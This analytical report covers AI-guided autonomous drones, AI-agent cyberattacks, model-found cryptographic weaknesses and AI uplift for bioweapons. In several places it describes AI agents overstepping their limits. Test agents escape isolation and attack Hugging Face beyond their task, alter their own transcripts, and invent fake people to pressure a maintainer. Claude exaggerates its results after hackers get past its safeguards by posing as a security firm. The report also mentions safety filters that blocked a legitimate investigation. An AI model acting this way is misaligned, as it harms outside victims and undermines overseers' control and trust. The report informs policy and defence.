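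The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them sent radio signals. The Molniya drones that investigators examined had a camera but no antenna, so nobody could have steered them or called them back. They carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer stored pictures of the terrain that the drones could use to stay on course.

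Investigators think an operator programmed the route to a particular site, such as a petrol station, and that the computer then searched for an object it had been trained to recognise, such as a propane tank. They could partly check this because the Russians had not encrypted the module and its recognition code was readable, as Katola (2026) also reported in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*.

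Most of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other wrecked drones, but the published account includes no picture of the drone that killed the three people. Still, a drone without an antenna can't have had a pilot, and similar wreckage had turned up before the attack. How much the computer decided remains uncertain. If the operator chose the petrol station and the software chose only the tank, the software's choice covered a few dozen metres, and the operator delegated much less than if the drone had been sent to search a district for people.

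Russian drones may already do something closer to the latter. In *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»*, a report for the Russian state outlet RT, Скубей (2026) wrote that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, had said Russian systems can recognise a soldier by his weapon. Beskrestnov named the new Molniya and an older drone, the V2U, as autonomous, and said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine, which did not yet use the technology on a large scale. Although RT had an obvious interest in publicising the remarks, Beskrestnov had little reason to flatter Russia.

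Fedorov says Ukraine is testing drones of this kind in Russian-occupied Crimea, and nobody has reported deaths from those tests. Russian security sources say in Lenta.ru's *ВСУ доверили удары по России ИИ* (2026) that Ukrainian drones with AI often fly deep into Russia without an operator. Flying without an operator does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, because it could be following a fixed route to fixed coordinates.

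On 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with larger drones that had autonomous guidance, according to *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). Some Russian designs can find, select and hit targets without an operator, and they run on hobbyist computers such as the Raspberry Pi 4 or a Chinese equivalent that costs about $100. Over 48 hours Russia also sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight, although such drones do better at night. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia was using the city to calibrate its camera guidance and checking the results in videos that residents posted. Daylight attacks also frighten people, as Luzghin notes, so the timing does not prove that testing was the main purpose.

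### Groups that coordinate

Drones in a swarm share information and divide the work, so that two do not attack the same vehicle and another takes over when one is lost. The six Molniyas that flew together over Zaporizhzhia sent no radio signals, so they were probably not coordinating and therefore not a swarm.

Ukraine has used small drone swarms in combat. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software for groups that typically have one scout and two attackers, and by September 2025 a Ukrainian unit reported having used it more than 100 times. People still approved the strikes. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses an unconfirmed report of a test around mid-2024 in which ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked with no human input. If the report is right, these drones chose human targets two years before the attack in Zaporizhzhia.

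### What generative AI adds

The weapons described so far use ordinary image recognition to lock on to targets and search for them. Image recognition models are smaller and faster than language models and can run on a $100 board, so none of these weapons needs a language model in flight. As Dubow (2026) points out in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Russia could therefore take a lead in autonomous drones while it lagged in large general models. A US–China agreement limited to the most advanced language models would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone.

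Generative AI contributes mainly by writing software before the flight. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a small group of Russian freelancers who used Claude from mid-May 2026 to build a swarm of FPV attack drones, called DronDoc or Serafim. Claude Code wrote and tested software to coordinate the drones, control their final approach and locate enemy drone pilots. The group designed the swarm to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a person's approval. A small language model on each drone was to decide whether to attack, observe or return.

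The group loaded code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm only in simulation. Anthropic banned the group's accounts and could not verify its claim to have funding from the Russian defence ministry. The project shows what a few people will attempt with a commercial model, but it is weak evidence of what Russia has in service.

Anthropic also measured how well models write guidance software. Each model wrote code to steer a simulated quadcopter into a vehicle 300 to 450 m away, which was marked only in the first camera frame. The model launched the quadcopter and used the flight data to revise the code, with 12 launches per trial and five trials per setting. The table gives the share of launches that hit the vehicle. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and the other four models are Anthropic's.

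| Setting | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| All nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

Opus 5 did best partly because it built a small physics model of the drone and tested its code there before using up a launch. No model consistently handled camouflage, evasive driving or decoys. The simulated pictures were simpler than real ones, which made the task easier. But the models also had no internet, ready-made tracking software or human partner, so Anthropic treats the scores as a minimum estimate of what they can do. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that models a year earlier were worse at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian,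 Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

Good code alone is not enough to make a weapon work. A group in northern Yemen used several Claude instances as a software team for a guided rocket. The group test-fired the rocket and, within hours, asked Claude why the test had failed.

Generative models can also produce artificial training pictures, such as a vehicle in snow or under netting, but the documented projects relied on real footage. Ukraine trained publicly available models on classified battlefield data, and the Russian freelancers used Ukrainian combat videos from the internet. Years of war have given both countries a stock of combat footage that the United States and China lack.

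Language models are most needed to turn a spoken order, such as "search the tree line and watch the bridge", into separate tasks for several drones. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million prize contest for such software. A misunderstood order could send the whole group to the wrong place, so a person would need to check the tasks before the drones set off.

### American and Chinese programmes

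The United States has so far fielded fewer drones than it has announced. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, which was to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. A second programme, Drone Dominance, began in December 2025 with about $1 billion. It planned to order 30,000 small attack drones at around $5,000 each, and later 150,000 at around $2,300. The programme puts quantity before autonomy, and even its lower price is more than four times that of a Ukrainian FPV drone.

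China has the larger industrial base, because its factories make most of the world's small drones and their parts. In December 2025 it first flew the Jiutian, a large jet-powered drone meant to release smaller ones in flight. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a system that it said lets one soldier supervise more than 200 drones. The government wants to impress with these displays, and China has not used either system in war.

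Each programme nevertheless gives the other government a reason to continue. Replicator's founders cited Chinese mass, and Chinese planners can now cite Replicator.

### Whether cheap autonomous drones change the balance

One argument that autonomy will bring a large change is that an attack would no longer be limited to as many drones as there are trained pilots and free radio channels. Under the square law that RAND's analysts used, numbers count more than quality, so an army that can launch hundreds of $500 drones together gains more than its spending suggests. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian AI-guided drones had cut Russian recruits' average survival time on the battlefield to 20 to 30 minutes, according to Dubovyk (2026), in *CIA Director*. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, sees the war as hastening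 the move to full autonomy.

Ratcliffe gave an average that outsiders cannot check. If it is roughly right, it suggests that cheap drones at the front help the defender, because attackers have to leave cover and cross open ground. Drones used against cities help the attacker, who can choose when and from which direction to strike, while the defender has to guard everything.

Sceptics reply that each advantage lasts only until the other side adapts. Kryzhanivska cites a Ukrainian officer who says light mid-range drones with warheads of up to 5 kg can no longer disrupt supply lines. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that Ukraine shot down its first AI-equipped Molniyas in July, within weeks of their appearance in large numbers. Ukraine's Blysk laser has since shot down a jet-powered drone. Some of the AI drones launched at Zaporizhzhia failed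 to explode.

Cameras also have weaknesses that radio does not, because fog, darkness, smoke and netting hide targets from them. In Anthropic's simulation, a dull paint colour brought Opus 5 down to 8% and every other model to zero, although camouflage works better there than it does in reality. In a separate test, Opus 5's code dropped payloads within 5 m of a slowly moving target on 76% of flights, but on only 28% when the target weaved and the wind gusted.

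Restricting the supply of parts would constrain Russia's drone programme less than its reliance on foreign electronics suggests. Russia is trying to build what *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) calls a sovereign drone ecosystem, but *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile* (UNITED24 Media) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence counted 93 foreign-made electronic parts in one new jet-powered drone. Most of the V2U's parts were Chinese. Washington and Beijing could in principle hamper the programme together, but *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Russia gets Nvidia's Jetson through resale markets, even though Nvidia does not sell it there. A hobbyist's computer that costs $100 would be harder still to withhold. Technical knowledge can spread too. Russian hackers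 stole the complete development kit for a drone vision system and then spent several days taking it apart.

The evidence that drones have changed this war is strong, but the evidence that autonomous drones have done so is much weaker. Fedorov's 95% covers drones of every kind, and Ratcliffe's "AI-guided" drones probably include many that only lock on to a target a pilot has chosen. A clearer test would compare losses on similar stretches of front with and without target-searching drones, but neither army has published such figures. Russia and Ukraine did not need an American or Chinese decision to start adopting these weapons, and they are adopting them faster than diplomats at the United Nations, who have discussed them since 2014, can agree on limits.

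## Cyber operations carried out by AI agents

An AI agent that breaks into computers needs only a capable language model, ordinary security software and computing time, whereas drones need factories, batteries and explosives. Anyone who can run one agent can run more by paying for more computing time. Governments have broken into each other's networks for decades to spy and sabotage. Since 2025, AI agents have taken over much of this work, and in July 2026 hundreds of them attacked a company without anyone ordering them to.

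### Which jobs agents do

AI agents have now carried out every stage of a typical intrusion in real networks. The attacker studies the target's systems, looks for a flaw, writes a program to exploit it, and gets into one machine. The attacker then collects passwords and digital keys, uses them to reach other machines, and copies any valuable data.

A human team needs several kinds of specialist for these stages and spends much of its time on attempts that fail. An agent can read an error message, change its approach and try again within seconds, at any hour. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published after agents had broken into its systems, that such tools lower the cost of a broad, patient campaign and work at machine speed.

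### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), released that November, describes the first large case to become public. Hackers used the company's model Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they got past Claude's safety training by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals first reported ‘AI-orchestrated cyber espionage’ campaign using Claude* (2025) lists reconnaissance, writing exploits and copying data among the stages Claude carried out with little human involvement.

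If an agent does 80 to 90 hours of an operation that used to take 100 hours of skilled work, people do the remaining 10 to 20, and the same team could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain may be smaller, because Anthropic's percentage is not a count of hours and the work left to people is probably the hardest part. Claude also exaggerated its successes, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, and the hackers got into only a few of their targets.

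Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Outsiders have to take this attribution largely on trust. The company could see the campaign only because the group used an American commercial model. If the group had run a downloadable model, such as the Chinese Kimi K3, on its own computers, no supplier would have been watching it.

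### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access.

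Some of the exercises were mistakenly made impossible. Agents stuck on these found a way to leave each other messages in an internal software store, which they also used to reach the internet. OpenAI let two researchers from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board.

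The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the flags by a shortcut, but their reasoning shows they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores. The investigators' counts are estimates because they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

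Several agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One of them paused for this reason, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. The episode shows that agents can organise a large attack that no person planned, but it does not measure how OpenAI's public products behave, because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test.

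### What the models can do in tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by how long the tasks it can complete would take a human expert. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, was 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the faster trend.

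AISI also has two simulated company networks that an agent must take over from a first foothold. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. In AISI's results from May 2026, a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and the other network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With so few attempts, chance could explain the gap between the two models. The firmer result, noted in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, is that more than one developer has reached this level.

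In a long attack, a small gain in the reliability of each step can greatly increase the chance of success. If the 32 steps are independent and the agent gets one try at each, it needs 96.3% reliability per step to complete 30% of attacks (0.963³² ≈ 0.30) and 98.4% to complete 60%. An improvement of about two percentage points per step therefore doubles the number of completed attacks. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step.

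AISI's simulated networks were small and had no defenders, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company's network. But the models in those tests are no longer the strongest. Before the July break-in, OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would at first get access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

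### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Most intrusions exploit mistakes in software, which a programmer can correct. Cryptography depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the two from their product can take longer than the age of the universe. If somebody finds a fast method for such a problem, every system that relies on it has to change. Large quantum computers could solve some of these problems, so the US standards agency NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on different problems.

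In July 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and had found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither result affected systems in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already replacing old algorithms and could test the new ones before depending on them.

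In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. According to them, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

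On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) advised operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). On the same day, the NSA and two other US offices said in a joint statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how these messages confused even security experts. Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards two days before the advisory, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) presented the advisory as a response to it. The joint statement later made clear that the two were unrelated.

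The two US statements are compatible, because the NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted messages to decrypt later. If a message must stay secret for ten years, an attack that becomes practical in year nine still exposes it. An executive order earlier in 2026 had moved the switchover deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030.

Britain reacted more calmly. Its National Cyber Security Centre called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must switch by the end of 2030. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and that the agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. He expected the discovery to remain a matter for national security agencies rather than criminals (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate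 from Anthropic research*).

Outsiders cannot check the discovery while the methods are secret. The British confirmation and the companies' willingness to pay for an early switch are good evidence that it is real, but they don't show how much work it would take to turn the mathematics into a usable attack.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Many governments and companies expect AI to help attackers before it helps defenders. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies wrote in an open letter that hospitals, water treatment plants and other essential services would face large numbers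 of attacks as AI made advanced hacking cheaper (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, some signatories sell AI for cyber defence and stand to profit from the alarm.

But the owner of a system can run the same models on it first and repair the faults they find. The companies' letter also makes this point, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. AISI tried this on a test copy of its research platform and found and fixed several real faults in two weeks. Hugging Face used language models to detect the July break-in and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

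A defender's head start helps more when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the defender finds and repairs each with a probability of 90%, and the attacker later finds each remaining flaw with a probability of 50%. If the two searches are independent, the attacker finds at least one flaw with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, which is barely lower than if the defender had repaired nothing. But if both sides use the same model in the same way, they will mostly find the same flaws, and a defender who searches first can repair most of those the attacker would have found.

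Defenders therefore benefit from getting strong models early, which is an argument for releasing Astra's hacking abilities to trusted testers first. But similar restrictions can also hurt defenders. When Hugging Face sent its attack logs to commercial models for analysis, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. Any head start from early access will also be short if OpenAI is right that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

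Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found, and this is easier for some organisations than for others. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, largely because big online services and phone makers update their products automatically. A water company, however, may own control equipment that nobody can update, and the NSA's advisory tells operators to sort out such equipment separately. Large technology companies will probably gain an advantage over attackers, but hospitals and waterworks will probably fall behind for some years, and a hostile state can choose to attack them instead.

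### An ordered attack or a runaway agent

When AI agents carry out a cyberattack, investigators have to ask whether anybody ordered it, as well as the usual question of who did it. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but not whose system it was or which model it used. It reported the intrusion to the police. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

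OpenAI did not know either until 20 July, when it linked its agents to the incident at Hugging Face. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what it meant. For at least four days after Hugging Face disclosed the incident publicly, OpenAI could have sincerely but wrongly denied involvement.

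In a second case that month, the agents were working for a government. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which the institute allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and used the Tor network, which disguises where internet traffic comes from. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

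A foreign intelligence service that traced the fake identities and disguised traffic to a British government institute would have taken them for a covert operation. The choice of target would not have revealed the truth either. Analysts often infer who is behind an attack from who would benefit, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a scoring rule that did not exist.

A government whose agents had run out of control would have trouble proving it. Suppose the victim thinks there is an 80% chance that the government ordered the attack, or odds of 4 to 1. A denial would not change this estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too. But suppose an innocent government would hand over its agents' logs 60% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time. If the victim receives the logs, the odds become 4 × 10/60, or 2 to 3, and the chance that the government ordered the attack falls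 to 40%.

Armed forces would be reluctant to share logs that reveal how their best agents work, so 60% may be too high. The logs might also be false. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. A US–China channel for reporting incidents would help only if it carried evidence as well as denials. It would be needed most if an agent strayed into a nuclear command network, because the victim might have little time to wait for an explanation.

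Proof of an accident would not settle who is responsible. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies even when they exceed their orders, but for a private company's actions only if the state directed or controlled them. By that standard, Britain would have been responsible for AISI's agents, while the United States could have denied responsibility for OpenAI's. Because most advanced agents belong to private companies, a hostile government could exploit this gap by working through those companies.

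### Disclosing a weakness or using it

A state that learns of a weakness can have it repaired, which protects its own people, or keep it secret and use it to spy. Let *V* be the value of the intelligence, *L* the damage if a rival finds the same weakness and uses it, and *q* the probability that this happens. The expected value of secrecy compared with disclosure is *V* − *qL*, which is positive only while *q* is below *V*/*L*. If the damage would be four times the value of the intelligence, the state should disclose the weakness once it thinks a rival has more than a 25% chance of finding and using it.

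Secrecy can also fail through theft. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and had a tool for exploiting it. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, and hackers published the stolen tool a month later. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the US government blamed on North Korea, used the flaw to disable unpatched computers around the world, including some in British hospitals.

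AI raises *q*, because a rival with a similar model may find the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI each found cryptographic weaknesses in recent months, though they have not said whether these were the same ones. Their statement notes that American labs are not the only ones doing research. It also cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The risk of rediscovery is a strong reason to fix weaknesses quickly, but a weaker reason to publish the method before they are fixed.

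The US government has so far chosen a middle course. It urged everyone to replace the old cryptography, told at least one ally more in private, and consulted with the companies on what to disclose and when. The joint statement does not stop US intelligence agencies from using the weaknesses in the meantime, including on messages they recorded years ago. Chinese officials have to assume that the agencies will do this, and have a reason to get their own laboratories to search for weaknesses.

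The two governments share an interest in safe banks and power grids, but an agreement not to use such discoveries would be nearly impossible to verify. Decrypting recorded messages leaves no trace in the victim's network. A promise to replace the old cryptography is easier to check, at least for public websites, because anyone who connects to one can see which algorithms it accepts.

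## AI help in making biological and chemical weapons

AI agents can carry out a cyberattack entirely by computer, but a person still has to make a biological or chemical weapon in a laboratory. A language model can explain published science to that person, help plan the work and suggest why an experiment failed. A design tool, which learns from molecules or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, can propose new chemicals, proteins or whole genomes. In the International AI Safety Report of 2026, Bengio and colleagues write that language-model agents can now operate design tools for people who would not know how to use them.

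### What design tools can propose

Researchers have used a design tool to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch, although it infects bacteria, not people. A drug-discovery program set to look for toxicity instead of avoiding it can propose 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would still take much more work, because AI designs often fail and somebody has to make and test the candidates.

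Some developers give their tools only to selected researchers, but many tools are free to download. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best tools. Another survey of 375 tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

### Trials of what people can do with AI

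To measure uplift, researchers give two groups the same task. One group can use AI, while the control group has only ordinary resources such as search engines and textbooks. If 30% of the first group succeed and 20% of the second, AI has multiplied the success rate by 1.5. Without a control group, researchers couldn't tell whether people succeeded because of AI or because the task was easy. A trial with a real weapon could break national law or a treaty, so researchers mostly use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

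Early trials found that AI gave little or no help, but they were small and tested models that are now long out of date. In 2025 Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Access to Claude helped substantially. The institute looked at seven AI companies and listed no such trial for the other six, which include the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu.

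The company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran a larger test on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Experts without AI had taken four of the tests, and the novices with models beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting the best out of them. Ten of the 57 did all the written and multiple-choice tests, so the 4.16 figure is less certain than it looks.

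Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, and the best evidence on whether AI helps novices do it comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. A randomly chosen half could use the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

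| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Organisers' assumption beforehand | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Average forecast in a survey of experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The models made no visible difference to the main result, and both groups did far worse than anyone had forecast. But only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The data fit anything from a three-quarters fall in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold rise. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, though the range still included no effect. People with models also got further through the steps, and those who succeeded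 at cell culture did so about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

SecureBio and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models frequently gave wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 recommended the right ones. The trial is therefore good evidence about the AI of mid-2025, but not about what the same people could do now.

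### How developers responded

In 2025 several companies could no longer rule out that a new model would help novices make a biological weapon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards for this reason. OpenAI took the same step with an agent product, though it wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence of the danger. The main safeguard is a classifier, a second program that reads questions and answers and blocks dangerous ones. The protections of that period were weak in practice. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants said they had little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models.

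Anthropic now judges its models against two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company ran two uplift trials on Mythos Preview in April 2026 and placed the model below CB-2. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, Mythos Preview over-complicated its plans and could not reliably tell which approaches would work.

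In June, Anthropic said its judgement that Mythos 5 fell below the second threshold was "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September, it again placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, above the first threshold and below the second, with some uncertainty.

An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees with the September conclusion but finds the evidence for it limited. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the central tests, only three gave feedback on chemical weapons, and the company disclosed no third-party check. A company that profits from releasing a model should not be the only judge of whether the model exceeds such a risk threshold.

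Anthropic has responded by selling two versions of its models. Vetted organisations can use Mythos directly, while everyone else gets Fable, which has the safeguards. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that when Fable 5's classifier flags a question about biology, a weaker model answers it. Anthropic keeps this division for its newest release, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that such models have enough knowledge of biology for people to misuse them for weapons.

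According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to refuse unsafe requests, adds classifiers as a further layer, and sets stricter limits for users it has flagged as high-risk. In its harder tests, an attacking program repeatedly tries to get unsafe help, and the model passes only if it never gives any. That is the right standard because small failure rates add up over many attempts. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting all of 100 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰). Companies therefore also need to notice and block users who keep trying.

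In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that the company blocked them although no law required it to. The five cases involved trained scientists, whereas most trials of AI help have tested novices.

### DNA orders as a checkpoint

To make a protein from a design, somebody must first make the DNA that encodes it. Laboratories usually order DNA from specialised companies, many of which check each order against a database of dangerous sequences. A team that included Microsoft researchers tested whether AI could evade these checks by changing a dangerous protein's sequence in ways meant to preserve its function.

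*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that thousands of sequences rewritten by AI passed through biosecurity screening programs unnoticed. The team kept the work confidential for two years and worked with the companies that supply the programs to repair them before publishing in *Science*. In a second trial, according to GlobalSpec, the repaired programs caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The team never made the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed ones would have been harmful.

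A 3% miss rate is better protection than it may seem, because AI designs often fail and an attacker would probably have to order several. If the misses are independent, the chance that five dangerous orders all pass is 0.03⁵, or about two in 100 million. They may not be independent, though, since a method that gets one order past the program may work again.

The larger gap is that not every order goes through a good screening program. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) notes that most screening is still voluntary and that standards differ between suppliers. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine doesn't need a supplier. James Diggans, who co-wrote the study, pointed out in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that makers of these machines can screen their customers, as a 2023 US executive order encouraged.

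Screening also does nothing about chemical weapons, which need no DNA. The equivalent checkpoint for them is the sale of precursors, the ingredients for making toxic chemicals. Bengio and colleagues found that chemical risks have received less testing than biological ones.

### Practical skill, materials and advice

Many scientists think current controls are good enough. They argue that knowledge was never the main obstacle, because much of it is already in the open literature. Someone planning an attack must also get equipment and regulated materials, avoid attention and perform delicate procedures that people normally learn from a colleague in the lab. The case of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo gives this argument some support. In the 1990s the cult had money and trained scientists, and it killed people on the Tokyo subway with a nerve agent, but its attempts with biological agents failed.

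The opposing view is that AI can teach much of what people used to learn from a colleague. A 2025 OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. In the laboratory trial, more than half of the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, although specialists had expected beginners to find this hard. Cloud laboratories, where machines do much of the work on customers' instructions, may spread such skills further, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

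The two sides differ most over why the novices of 2025 failed. Better models will help only a little if the novices lacked manual skill, but may help a lot if they were given bad advice. The transcripts that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed support the bad-advice explanation for at least part of the work, but no written test can settle how large that part is. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far the results of such tests are from an estimate of actual risk. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models would be more informative than another set of exam questions.

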